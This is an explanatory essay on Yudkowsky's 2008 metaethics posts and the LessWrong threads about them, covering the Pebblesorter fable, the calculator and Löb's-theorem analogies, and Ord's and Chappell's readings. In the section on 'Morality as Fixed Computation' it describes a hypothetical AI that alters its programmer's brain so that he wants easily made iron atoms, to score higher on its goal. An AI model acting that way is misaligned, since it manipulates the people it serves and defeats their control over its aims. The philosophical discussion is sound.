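# What Did Yudkowsky's Metaethics Sequence Claim? The Debate on LessWrong

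## What did the 2008 posts say, and where were they argued over?

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. A metaethicist might ask what people mean when they call a hungry man's theft of bread wrong, and whether that claim could be true. Whether he may steal the bread is an ordinary moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* entry lists among the field's puzzles whether morality is more a matter of taste than of truth, and where moral facts come from if there are any.

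In the summer of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published a series of posts about metaethics on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson and others. He was working on what he called Friendly AI, meaning a machine more intelligent than people that would still do what is right, and he thought nobody could build one without knowing what "right" referred to. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog with threaded comments, which now hosts the old posts and their comments. LessWrong's *Metaethics Sequence* page dates the core of the series from 20 June to 22 August 2008, with a good deal of related writing before and after.

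### No argument moves every mind

The sequence starts with persuasion and only later turns to morality. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (26 June 2008), Yudkowsky claims that no argument, however good, would convince every possible mind.

Yudkowsky begins by counting the minds that a trillion bits could specify. There are up to two to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. This is suggestive at best, because a large number of cases doesn't guarantee an exception. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers, and none of them are odd.

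Yudkowsky holds that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds", and his main support for this is a physical argument. A mind is a physical system, and its assent to an argument is an event in that system, such as a transistor's output going to +3 volts. An engineer could build a near-copy with one extra part that sets the same transistor to −3 volts at the same moment. (Yudkowsky makes the extra part a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor.) The copy would receive the same argument and not assent, and nothing in the argument could prevent that.

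How much this proves depends on what counts as a mind, which made one commenter under the post uneasy. The conclusion follows almost trivially if any suitably wired machine counts. If a mind must reason fairly well, the grey man example proves less, but a defender of universal arguments then has to say how well it must reason and why that includes caring about morality.

The same is true outside ethics. Yudkowsky gives the example of two observers who have drawn four red balls and one white from a barrel. One uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of red balls and two to the total, so the probability that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. The other applies the laws of probability just as faithfully but started from different assumptions about the barrel, and arrives at 2/7. No argument that starts without assumptions will bring them to agree, because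 a mind with no assumptions would be, Yudkowsky says, a rock rather than a neutral judge. Yet few people conclude that the colour of the next ball is a matter of opinion. If failing to persuade every possible mind made a subject arbitrary, physics would be arbitrary too, so he thinks something else must make a claim valid or objective.

Yudkowsky denied that any argument would persuade every possible mind, though he did expect some to work on any neurologically normal human. In practice, he was arguing against the hope that a sufficiently advanced AI would arrive at the true morality unaided. When a commenter suggested telling an AI what various people believe about right and wrong and letting it work out who was correct, Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would use to make that judgement and where that code had come from.

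### What "right" names

*The Meaning of Right*, posted on 29 July, is the central post in the series. Yudkowsky approaches the word "right" indirectly, by asking how a human brain comes to apply it to anything.

Suppose a train is bearing down on a child tied to the tracks, and flipping a switch would stop it. If flipping the switch is right, then so is pulling a string tied to the switch, and so is pressing a button that tugs on the string. Rightness passes backward from effects to causes. Anyone who keeps asking "why?" is led from the button to the string, to the switch, and then to the child. Answers of this kind end there, because the child should live, and not for the sake of anything further.

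A simple planning program marks every situation it could reach from its available actions, then works backward from its goal and marks every situation that leads there. It has a plan when a situation gets both marks. Yudkowsky proposes that the sense that an act is right is how the backward marking feels to the person whose brain is doing it.

A machine built only to rescue children would need one short criterion, whether the action leads to the child living. The human criterion is so vast that nobody can write it all down, though people use it all day. Yudkowsky lists only the beginning (did everyone survive, are people happy, do they control their own lives). The criterion also includes the moral arguments that would change a person's mind if the person heard them, so it goes well beyond anyone's present opinions.

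Yudkowsky thinks people can't set aside their own moral standards, even when they claim total ignorance. Someone who says he knows nothing about morality will still reject the suggestion that right action is whatever the Emperor Ming commands, which shows that he was already applying some standard.

The next step produced much of the later argument. Yudkowsky treats "right" as needing one input, the act or situation, because the standard for judging it is already part of the word's meaning. The alternative is to treat it as needing two inputs, a person and an act, and to judge the act by that person's standard. Suppose someone slips Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people. On the two-input reading, killing has now become right for him. On his own reading, the pill changes what he will do, but killing is as wrong as before, because whether an act is right depends, among many other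 things, on whether anyone gets killed, and not on what he wants.

Yudkowsky's post of 8 August, *Morality as Fixed Computation*, makes the point with two calculators. He wrote it after rejecting a one-line paraphrase by the philosopher Toby Ord. When someone presses 2, +, 3, an ordinary calculator works out the sum of two and three, while a peculiar one works out what it will itself display. The ordinary calculator is wrong if it malfunctions and shows 6, but the peculiar one can't be wrong, because whatever it displays is the correct result of its calculation. Yudkowsky thinks that human moral thought resembles the ordinary calculator, and that this is why wanting something does not make it right. Moral arguments can still change people's aims, and even what they accept as a moral argument, but morality is "fixed" in the sense that all of that change grows out of one particular starting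 point.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Meaning of Right* that moral judgements can be true or false, though his theory so far may sound like one of psychology alone. He compares them to the judgements of imaginary people who see at a glance what remainder any group of objects leaves when divided by five. Seventeen apples look "remainder-2-ish" to them. No instrument would find the remainder in the apples as it might find an electric charge, but it is still true that the remainder is 2 and false that it is 3. On his account, a moral judgement likewise combines ordinary fact (the child did survive) with something closer to calculation (an outcome like this one is right). People can get such judgements wrong, including whole societies that kept slaves and saw nothing wrong with it.

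Yudkowsky says plainly that he cannot supply a morality that binds every mind. He is hopeful about agreement among human beings. Three people who find a pie will all think of dividing it into thirds, and two people in a heated moral quarrel might be much closer if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, though he adds that they might not be. But moral argument does not move a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe, and the machine need not have made a mistake. In a 2010 thread he imagined aliens who eat their babies. He supposed that, once translators had done their work, the aliens would agree with humans about what is moral and humans would agree with the aliens about what is "babyeating", but they would differ in which of these facts moved them to act. On this view, a paperclip maximiser's indifference to morality does not show that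 any moral claim is false.

Eleven days after *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky tried again, worried that he had buried the punchline. LessWrong's *Metaethics* page lists the second post, *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, under 9 August. In it he wrote that goodness cannot be detached from happiness, truth and living children and attached to something else. The question of what makes happiness good therefore either has a very quick answer or is malformed. He had already compared it to asking why 4 = 4, as opposed to why 2 + 2 = 4. In his view, anyone who wants a justification for dragging the child off the tracks should look at the child.

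### The Pebblesorters

The next day's post, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, is a fable about a species that cares only about building heaps of pebbles of the correct size and scattering the incorrect ones. The Pebblesorters cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles.

Seven pebbles will form a single line but no rectangle, so a heap of 7 is correct. Eight pebbles make two rows of four, so 8 is incorrect, and every Pebblesorter can feel that it is. Ninety-one is harder. It isn't even, it doesn't end in 0 or 5, and its digits add up to 10, so 3 doesn't divide it. It looks respectable until somebody tries sevens and lays out seven rows of thirteen. In the story a ruler named Biko proclaims a heap of 91 correct, and his admirers build more. Over several centuries the better-educated Pebblesorters come to doubt it,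 and in the end they scatter every heap of 91, Biko's original included. The decisive argument, so far as they can put it into words, is "But… 13!" Much later two countries fight a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, and it ends when a philosopher places a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. (103 × 19 = 1957.)

Biko's heap of 91 pebbles was incorrect on the day he built it, although nobody alive could have shown why, just as a human practice can be morally wrong while everyone approves of it. Like people arguing about morality, the Pebblesorters argue from intuition and example, without a definition, and they still get closer to the truth. The story's sceptics, the Heap Relativists, say that opinion about heaps has only drifted at random and that later ages call their own drift progress. They are mistaken, because a heap of 91 is incorrect whatever anyone thinks of it.

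Still, the facts that settle these quarrels don't motivate anyone with different concerns. A human reader can accept that 91 is 7 times 13 without wanting to scatter a heap of 91 pebbles. The Pebblesorters overlook this when they start to build AI. They have noticed that smarter creatures make better heaps (their nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of 2 and 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9), and they infer that a superintelligent machine would recognize correct heaps and build those. They assume that if Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would have noticed the error and rewritten its own goal. By the argument of *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, the AI could have found the factors instantly and kept building heaps of 91.

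The Heap Relativists are right about AI and wrong about heaps, while the reverse is true of the ordinary Pebblesorters. A reader who assumes that either group speaks for Yudkowsky gets only half of his view, as some of the first commenters seem to have done. Allan Crossman took the lesson to be that belief in an objective morality is dangerous for anyone building an AI. Another commenter thought the story implied that the relativists were right. A third objected that a superintelligence would recognise that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, so if they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make one of 8. That objection has some force against the story, since a test for primes fits into a few lines of code. But it assumes that the Pebblesorters have already done the hard part, which is to give the machine the goal of making correct heaps when none of them can say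 what "correct" means.

A commenter, ShardPhoenix, complained that the analogy is strained because human morality is presumably far more complicated than "prime numbers = good". The analogy is strained in that way, though Yudkowsky would hardly disagree that morality is complicated. He needed a rule simple enough for readers to spot from outside, and even so, one reader admitted missing the primes until ShardPhoenix mentioned them.

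### Some terms, and one that nobody agreed on

The later threads are full of philosophers' vocabulary. Most of it is easy enough with an example to hand.

Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences state something that can be true or false. To a cognitivist, "stealing is wrong" is like "there's salt in this soup", which can be false, and unlike "Yuck!", which can't. Moral realism adds that some moral claims are true and, on the usual definition, true independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist holds that slavery was wrong even in a town where everybody liked it.

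Subjectivism is the view that the attitudes of some person or group make moral claims true, just as a speaker's enjoyment of liquorice makes it true that liquorice is delicious to that speaker. Relativism is the view that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group whose standard one applies, just as "Drivers must keep left" is true in Britain and false in France. A view can be subjectivist without being relativist, though people often confuse the two. If the wishes of a club's dead founder permanently settle the rules for all members, the rules depend on somebody's attitudes but do not vary from member to member.

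The remaining pair concerns how words refer to things. "My dentist" and "the woman upstairs" may refer to one person but differ in sense, the way each phrase picks her out. A patient could know her under both descriptions for years without realising they were the same person. A rigid designator is a term that names the same thing in every possible situation, including those where the speakers are different. If France had moved its government to Lyon, "the capital of France" would refer to Lyon, but "Paris", as people actually use the name, would still refer to Paris. Some readers later applied this term to the pill case. If "right" rigidly names one computation, then imagining people with murderous brains does not change what the word names.

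The definition of moral realism is disputed, both among philosophers and on LessWrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright, who thought that for most audiences, a philosopher who declares herself a realist about ethics has "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* (2010), a LessWrong user called Roko gave a very demanding definition, on which all or almost all beings, whether human, alien or artificial, would agree on what state the universe ought to be in, and would help to bring it about, once they had enough computing power and a sound grasp of science. Toby Ord had pointed out that 56.3% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, against 27.7% for anti-realism. Roko replied that most of the 56.3% meant nothing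 nearly so strong. That seems fair, so the survey is very weak evidence about Roko's version.

Yudkowsky answered in the same thread by distinguishing two claims that people call realism. The first is that moral statements answer a well-formed question and have a truth value. The second is that morality consists of some transcendent stuff that compels all agents to obey and that could make murder right if it were in a different state. He accepted only the first, which he preferred to call cognitivism because that word was less ambiguous. The post *Questions for Moral Realists* instead divides realism into three claims. Its author accepts that moral statements succeed in referring to something real, but rejects the claim that there is only one true moral standard. LessWrong's own summary loosely classes Yudkowsky as a cognitivist and not a realist, on the grounds that he denies that moral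 sentences refer to facts about the world. But he meets the weaker of his own two definitions of realism, so whether he counts as a moral realist depends on which definition is used.

### The threads

The argument began in the 2008 comments and resumed in later posts. Roko's post set off a long exchange in which Yudkowsky told several readers that they were missing a point, and people were still replying there in 2014. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who called metaethics his specialty and would later run Yudkowsky's research institute, asked for help working out what the theory was. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2012 in *By Which It May Be Judged*, part of a new series on truth and logic. In autumn 2013 Chris Hallquist, another LessWrong writer, asked why readers had not understood the original posts.

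The debate hasn't quite stopped. The Pebblesorter story is linked in a LessWrong comment of 20 October 2025, under a post about the lessons of COVID-19, and in a February 2026 post on whether sentient Pebblesorters are possible. The table lists the main threads, with the comment counts LessWrong showed in 2025.

| Date | Thread | Opened by | Comments | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2008 | Comments on the original posts | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 58 on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, 156 on *The Meaning of Right*, 33 on *Inseparably Right* | Among others: if each speaker's "right" names that speaker's own standard, how can two people disagree? |
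| By 1 February 2010 | *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* | Roko | – | Does it add anything to call one's own standard "true goodness"? |
| 29 January 2011 | *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* | Luke Muehlhauser | 375 | Where does Yudkowsky stand on the standard philosophical debates? |
| 10 December 2012 | *By Which It May Be Judged* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 941 | What could make a moral claim true, if only physical events and logical implications make anything true? |
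| 29 October 2013 | *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* | Chris Hallquist | 231 | Why did so many readers fail to follow the 2008 posts? |

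## What did Yudkowsky think his readers had missed?

The first comment under *The Meaning of Right* came from Robin Hanson, who wanted a summary. He wrote that people expect intellectuals to put their core claims into a few sentences, even if they also write long books. Yudkowsky agreed that the post needed a summary but thought it "wiser to write first and summarize afterward", because otherwise he was never quite sure what there was to summarise.

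Toby Ord then tried to write one for him. "I should X", he suggested, means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed. By "fully informed" Ord meant knowing all the relevant facts and having access to the best philosophical arguments. He had a longer version for judgements about other people. If Anna judges that Ben should apologise, she means that she would want him to apologise if she were fully informed. Anna can be mistaken on this account, since she may not know what she would want with better information, so there is some point in arguing with her. But Ord noted that two people could make opposite judgements and both be correct. Anna might be right that Ben should apologise while Carla is right that he shouldn't.

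Ord had some basis for this in the text. Yudkowsky had called his present values an approximation to the morality he would have if he heard all the arguments, so far as such a thing is coherent. Hanson had also suggested, as one possible reading, that morality is what people would want if they had thought everything through. Yudkowsky nevertheless rejected Ord's sentence and wrote a new post to explain why, saying "Toby's a pro, so if he didn't get it, I'd better try again".

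### A machine that does what its owner wants

The reply, *Morality as Fixed Computation*, starts with a programmer who builds an AI and tries to give it the goal "Do what I want." Yudkowsky supposes that this goes fairly well, and that the AI ends up valuing possible states of the world like this:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | 20 |
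| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | 60 |

The numbers fit a rule that things count only if the programmer wants them, and count double if he wants them strongly. If he weakly wants something that is hard to get, the AI can score higher by altering his brain so that he strongly wants something easy to make, and then making a great deal of it. Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms, because they are very stable. The AI would then destroy the world in the course of giving the programmer exactly what he now wants.

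Yudkowsky considers some repairs and rejects them all. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it still has a reason to make him want something it can supply with near certainty. A ban on modifying the programmer would also stop the AI from talking to him, since talking to people changes them. If the ban covers only certain kinds of modification, a superintelligent AI has a reason to look for one the ban doesn't cover.

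His explanation is that the AI judges futures by a different standard from the one people use. If people judged a future good whenever it contained whatever their brains then wanted, they would ask to be made to want something easy to provide. One commenter questioned whether people really don't do this, since some study ascetic philosophies in order to want less, and doubted that anyone would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another commenter replied that such people change what they want as a means and keep the same ultimate ends. That reply seems right about the pill, but perhaps less obviously right about the ascetics.

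This argument applies to Ord up to a point, even though he had not proposed that "right" means whatever someone wants. Suppose the programmer tells the AI to do what he would want if he were fully informed. The AI could still alter him so thoroughly that he would want iron even after hearing every fact and argument. Adding "fully informed" doesn't help unless the instruction also specifies which version of the programmer counts.

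One commenter proposed telling the AI to do what its owner would have wanted at the time he built it. Another proposed defining human values by what happened before the AI was switched on, and complained that this "fairly obvious easy fix" looked very much like the patch that Yudkowsky had declared impossible. This is a good objection to his remark about patches. But the fix works by tying the machine to a fixed starting point, and Yudkowsky was trying to show that "right" already has one. Ord could have made the same repair by saying that "I should X" means that I, as I actually am now, would attempt to X if fully informed. The story of the machine doesn't refute that version.

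Yudkowsky aimed to go further and take wanting out of the meaning altogether. He returns to the ordinary calculator, which works out 2 + 3, and imagines that it can build an AI but can't read its own circuits. It has always been asking a question without knowing what the question is, so it needs the AI to find the question in its transistors and answer it. Rewarding the AI for answering whatever the calculator happens to ask would be a mistake, because the AI could then rewire the calculator to ask something easier.

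In Yudkowsky's view, the moral question is written in a person's brain but isn't about the brain. "I should X" means that X answers a question that begins with what will save my people and how we can all have more fun, and continues through about a thousand other things. One reader asked whether he literally meant a thousand, which the reader called "tiny". Yudkowsky thought a reader would have understood him once this formulation and Ord's seemed as distinct as the word "snow" and actual snow.

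### Where does the question come from?

Ord said he was partly glad his summary was wrong, because he thought the position it described was false. But he still couldn't tell what Yudkowsky's position was. He asked, if each person P has a question Q_P, where that question comes from. He also asked whether, if P's preferences change one day, P meant something different by "should" before that day, or was mistaken either before or after it.

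Yudkowsky thought that the first of these questions combined several separate questions. Evolution and culture caused Q_P. A well-designed AI would learn it by studying P's brain. P could justify it only by appealing to Q_P itself. He also distinguished Q_P, a starting point that includes how P would respond to arguments, from EV_Q_P, the result of extrapolating from it. If P's preferences change in a way that Q_P or EV_Q_P supports, P has made moral progress. If a hostile AI reprograms P, the AI has harmed P, and something other than "should" now directs P's actions.

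Ord still found this too loose, so he gave a deliberately simple example. Mary values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would bring her to value the total of everyone's pleasure, and no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether Q_Mary is about Mary's pleasure or everyone's. On his summary it would be about everyone's, since that is what she would want after hearing all the arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary includes both her present concern and her openness to argument, but that "should" ought to refer to EV_Q_Mary, which may well be about the total of everyone's pleasure.

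So in the simplest case Ord could think of, the theory gave the same answer as the summary Yudkowsky had rejected. Ord does not seem to have been badly wrong about which actions the theory would recommend. The disagreement was over what the word means and who decides what counts as being fully informed.

A commenter raised a further difficulty with the Mary example when LessWrong reran the post in July 2012 as *Seq Rerun Morality as Fixed Computation*. The commenter asked whether the arguments would improve Mary or damage her if she responded to them only because of a bug in her brain and was otherwise entirely happy with her selfish desires. The answer depends on whether the bug is part of her starting point. Yudkowsky's distinction between progress and harm presupposes an answer to that, so it can't settle it.

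Another commenter in 2008, apparently Hanson, made a related complaint. Yudkowsky approved of some influences on his moral beliefs and disapproved of others, but he wouldn't define the good ones as those that bring a person closer to what they would believe after understanding all the relevant arguments. The commenter wanted to know how he told them apart. Yudkowsky said he would willingly use such a definition if he thought it would work. But the word "relevant" already assumes that learning a fact is an acceptable influence and being drugged is not. People might also reach different beliefs if they heard the same arguments in a different order. Somebody has to choose how to work out what a person would believe, and that choice is itself a moral judgement made with present standards.

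The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that changed his mind even if it told him only new facts. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and wouldn't trust others to tell him the truth. He thought that, for everyday purposes, anyone who tells you a true fact that affects your morality is helping you. But the order of the arguments matters when a superintelligence can search vast numbers of them for the sequence that will have the intended effect.

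Yudkowsky wrote in this exchange that the extrapolation can't be defined by its own output, because such a definition either never finishes or allows any result. This remark points towards his later diagnosis.

### Three systems of arithmetic

Yudkowsky had begun to suspect that he had skipped some steps. In *The Meaning of Right* he twice wished that he had given an idea its own post earlier, and in the comments he admitted that "there are many other topics I should have posted on first". By 19 August he was writing of "unexpectedly large inferential distances", meaning that readers needed many more intermediate steps than he had supplied. He had tried calling morality a "computation" and, when that failed, had explained "computation" as an "abstracted idealized dynamic", but readers still didn't understand the difference between doing the right thing, doing the human thing and doing one's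 own thing.

He wondered whether he found the difference easy because he had learned a similar one in mathematical logic. *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can’t Trust Yourself*, a thread from LessWrong's later rereading of the posts, summarises his advice as trusting thoughts because trustworthy rules generated them, not because you think them.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Nobody has ever found a false statement about the numbers that PA proves, so it seems harmless to add the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. This means adding the axiom "if PA proves T, then T" for each arithmetical sentence T. Yudkowsky calls the enlarged system PA+1.

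PA+1 is a stronger system than PA. One of its new axioms is "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 isn't equal to 1, PA+1 proves that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Like PA+1, Self-PA adds axioms to PA, but they are about Self-PA's own proofs rather than PA's. For each statement T, it has the axiom "if Self-PA proves T, then T". By Löb's theorem, if PA or any reasonable extension of it proves "if T is provable in this system, then T", it also proves T. Self-PA therefore proves every statement, including false ones, which makes it inconsistent.

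1. Using Gödel's methods, construct a sentence L that the system can prove equivalent to "if L is provable, then T".
2. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then T" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L. The system can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is a matter of routine. Putting these together, T is provable. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then T is provable".
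3. By assumption, the system proves "if T is provable, then T". So it proves "if L is provable, then T".
4. But that is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
5. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it proves T.

Self-PA has the assumption in step 3 as an axiom for every T, so it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. PA+1 doesn't have this problem. Its extra axioms are about proofs in PA, which is a different system, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

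One commenter under the post asked how to write down Self-PA rigorously, since its axioms have to mention the system they belong to. Another showed how to build a similar system. Gödel's methods yield a sentence equivalent to the claim that PA stays consistent when that sentence is added to it. Adding this sentence to PA produces a system that proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent.

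Yudkowsky compared the systems to his calculators. PA is like the calculator that works out 2 + 3. Self-PA is like the one that works out what it will itself display, and would be correct even if it displayed 54. For PA+1 he added a new calculator, which works out what the first one displays when someone presses 2, +, 3, and also gets 5. Reasoning about a calculator is fine as long as something other than the calculator doing the reasoning settles the answer.

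### No license to be human

In the moral version, someone who is simply moved by a moral argument is in the position of PA. A person might accept, for instance, that an interracial marriage is fine because it hurts nobody and both people consent. Yudkowsky had used this example in *The Meaning of Right*, against an imaginary opponent who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that his disgust is a moral intuition. The opponent treats having an intuition as a reason. Yudkowsky replies that there is no general rule that people should obey their intuitions. People use intuitions all the time to weigh arguments, but they rarely have reason to cite them.

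Someone who reflects on particular values, such as happiness and fairness, and endorses them is more like PA+1. Self-PA corresponds to someone who thinks that whatever he approves of is right because he approves of it, or that whatever humans approve of is right because humans approve of it.

The next day, 20 August, Yudkowsky applied this to human beings in general. "There's no license to be human", he wrote, "and it doesn't justify anything." Readers had suggested that he call the human standard "h-right", to go with "p-right", his own label for what the Pebblesorters care about. He refused, because "h-right" suggests that being human is what makes an action right. He also thought that "p-right" had probably added to the confusion. The Pebblesorters are trying to build prime heaps, not the kind of heap that a Pebblesorter would build. In the same way, he said, he was trying to do what was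 right, not the human thing or even whatever would be consistent by his own standards.

He also denied that being satisfied with one's own standards is enough to make them correct. If five people survey a city and draw maps of it, their maps should roughly agree, but a man could sit at home with the blinds closed, invent a map and make four copies, and those five maps would agree perfectly. Yudkowsky imagines creatures called Anti-Inductors, who think that a coin becomes less likely to land heads each time they see it land heads. When told that this reasoning has never worked, they take that as a reason to expect it to work next time, so it passes by their own standards. He says of them, "They're wrong, I'm right". He knew how this might sound, and asked readers to forget for a moment whether it was philosophically defensible and use their own ideas about evidence to decide whether it was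 true.

The analogy with logic makes the distinction clearer, but it doesn't show that the rejected moral view is false. Löb's theorem proves that Self-PA is inconsistent, whereas someone could consistently hold that human approval makes things right, however unattractive that view might be. Yudkowsky claimed only an analogy, and said the distinction was worth having even if Löb's theorem turned out not to apply directly.

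The analogy is also weak on the point that worried his critics most. A reader in the rerun thread explained that to trust PA is to believe that it proves only true things, which nobody can establish inside PA but somebody might establish from outside. The reader added that PA makes no claims about ethics, where people need some way to show that a moral statement is false. On Yudkowsky's account, people do that with the moral standard they already have. He might answer, correctly, that they also check their reasoning about numbers with more reasoning, but this is unlikely to satisfy somebody who wants to know what makes the human standard the correct one.

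### Had the critics confused the levels?

Commenters resisted Yudkowsky's diagnosis straight away. Under the post of 19 August, a commenter called IL raised an objection that he didn't think came from mixing levels. IL accepted that people judge moral arguments by their values and that good arguments then change those values, but he doubted that one person's values would always settle in the same place, whichever arguments that person heard first. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said they would, and warned IL against taking his views from people who were attacking them. He was right about the text, which had said only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". IL had therefore misread him, but not by mixing levels. Another commenter praised the material on Löb's theorem but still advised Yudkowsky to present human values as a preference and be "an out-of-the-closet-relativist".

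Caledonian, one of the fiercest critics in the 2008 threads, accused Yudkowsky of building castles in the clouds and claiming that the roof held up the foundations. Another commenter replied that no castle has solid foundations, and agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could give a Pebblesorter a reason to care about human morality. But this commenter also thought that, in ordinary speech, the Pebblesorters would have a moral code of their own, which required them to stack pebbles in prime heaps. The commenter seems to have understood Yudkowsky up to that point, but disagreed with him about how people use the word "moral".

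The most direct challenge came in 2011, in the thread where Luke Muehlhauser asked what the theory was. The philosopher Richard Chappell had suggested there that readers were confusing what "right" means with the facts about speakers that give it that meaning. A user called komponisto thought this was an excellent summary of the theory, but denied that the confusion explained the objections. Komponisto wrote that Yudkowsky had made that mistake in his discussion of Löb's theorem, and that sophisticated readers could surely tell logical levels apart. Komponisto could do so too, and still didn't think the theory was non-relativist enough to satisfy the sort of people who worry about relativism.

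It counts in komponisto's favour that he wasn't trying to refute the theory. He thought the critics had understood it and correctly noticed that something was missing, and that their only mistake was to think any theory could supply it. He believed none could, because information about morality exists only in minds, and many possible minds don't contain it.

His claim about other readers rests mainly on his own case, but some readers clearly did confuse the levels. In the same 2011 thread, someone summarised the theory "in a nutshell" as the view that you should maximise your preferences, whatever they may be. Yudkowsky had spent much of August 2008 denying that. When Muehlhauser asked whether anything besides a man's preferences could justify saying what the man should do, Yudkowsky again explained that the man's preferences are about things like fairness, not about his own preferences.

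But the diagnosis fits Ord and Hanson poorly. Ord carefully distinguished what Mary wants now from what she would want after hearing the arguments, and asked which of them "should" refers to. Hanson asked how Yudkowsky sorted good influences from bad ones. Someone could keep PA, PA+1 and Self-PA separate and still need answers to both questions. Yudkowsky answered them, at least in part, in the comments, and his answers there are more precise than most of what he wrote in the posts.

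Some of the trouble was probably vocabulary. Before offering his summary, Ord had objected to the idea that rightness flows backward from an effect to its cause. Suppose the only way to press the button that saves the child is to shoot somebody who will fall on it. Yudkowsky answered that wrongness flows back from the shooting too, and outweighs the rightness. Ord replied that philosophers would use "goodness", not "rightness", for something that can be added up and outweighed in this way. Yudkowsky did give up his private usage of "metaethics", though he said the standard one still sounded wrong to him. Muehlhauser complained in 2011 that understanding Yudkowsky's terms would take hundreds of posts. In a survey of LessWrong readers that year, only 23.2 per cent said they had read almost all of the sequences, the long series of posts that includes the ones on metaethics.

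### The verdict on his own posts

Yudkowsky seems to have thought the series had failed in its main purpose. The *Metaethics* page on LessWrong's wiki reports that he worried it had "failed to convey his central point", though the page doesn't quote him or give a date. That worry is consistent with what he wrote on 19 August 2008, when he recalled having believed that all the prerequisites for explaining metaethics were in place and added, "I'm no longer sure I'm even close."

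According to the wiki, Yudkowsky approached the problem differently in *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*, the 2012 series that includes *By Which It May Be Judged*. It is hard to tell how much this helped. *By Which It May Be Judged* drew six times as many comments as *The Meaning of Right*, but people comment when they are confused as well as when they are convinced. Less than a year later, Chris Hallquist was asking why readers hadn't understood the sequence. His question was about the 2008 posts, so it doesn't show that the later series failed, but it suggests that the series hadn't fully cleared up the confusion. The wiki's summary of the sequence may draw on the later series. It describes moral thought as being about a subject that axioms could pin down, so that moral judgements can be true or false, though not every possible mind would find those truths compelling. This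 is the kind of short statement Hanson had asked for in the first comment, and it doesn't rely on calculators or Löb's theorem, but it leaves Ord's questions unanswered.

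## Does "right" describe our values or name what they pick out?

In *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, posting on LessWrong as lukeprog, wrote that he couldn't work out Yudkowsky's position and that large parts of the series still made no sense to him after two readings. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had told him that the theory resembled Michael Smith's, which explains what is right in terms of what people would want if they were fully rational, but Muehlhauser didn't see the resemblance.

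The reply with the most votes came from Richard Chappell, who explained the theory although he rejected it. Muehlhauser later added a note to his post saying that Chappell's reply had made sense of the theory for him.

### Chappell's reading

Chappell separates what "right" means from the reason it has that meaning. On his reading, Yudkowsky makes two claims:

- "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things in the world, such as happiness and fairness.
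- "Right" means this because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would do so after suitable reflection.

The speaker's desires explain only why "right" refers to what it does. Suppose two parents name their daughter Ruth because they are fond of an aunt of the same name. Their fondness explains why the girl has that name, but "Ruth is tall" is a claim about her height. A reader who confuses the reason a word refers to something with what the word is used to say will think "right" means "what I desire".

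This is also why murder stays wrong if I imagine having a serial killer's desires. With those desires I would use "right" for different things, and so would speak a slightly different language. When KillerRichard, Chappell's name for a murderous version of himself, says that murder is right, his sentence is true in his language. But Chappell has to describe the imagined world in the language he actually speaks, and in that language it is true that murder is wrong there too. (Similarly, if people somewhere use "dog" for cats, their sentence "Dogs purr" is true, but dogs still don't purr.) Chappell and KillerRichard therefore don't contradict each other, because they mean different things by "right".

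Chappell saw some virtues in the theory. It implies that a machine can't improve the world by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy, like the desire for iron atoms, because new desires don't change what X, Y and Z are. The theory also fits ordinary moral talk better than simple subjectivism does. A man who pulls a child off the tracks will say that the child was in danger, and is unlikely to mention his own desires. Chappell compared this with the philosopher Mark Schroeder's view that people's reasons lie in what they desire, not in the fact that they desire it. The theory is also naturalistic, so it needs no moral facts beyond the natural world. But Chappell would sooner have recommended the error theory associated with J. L. Mackie to anyone who wanted that. Error theory holds that moral claims are false because they are about objective requirements that don't exist.

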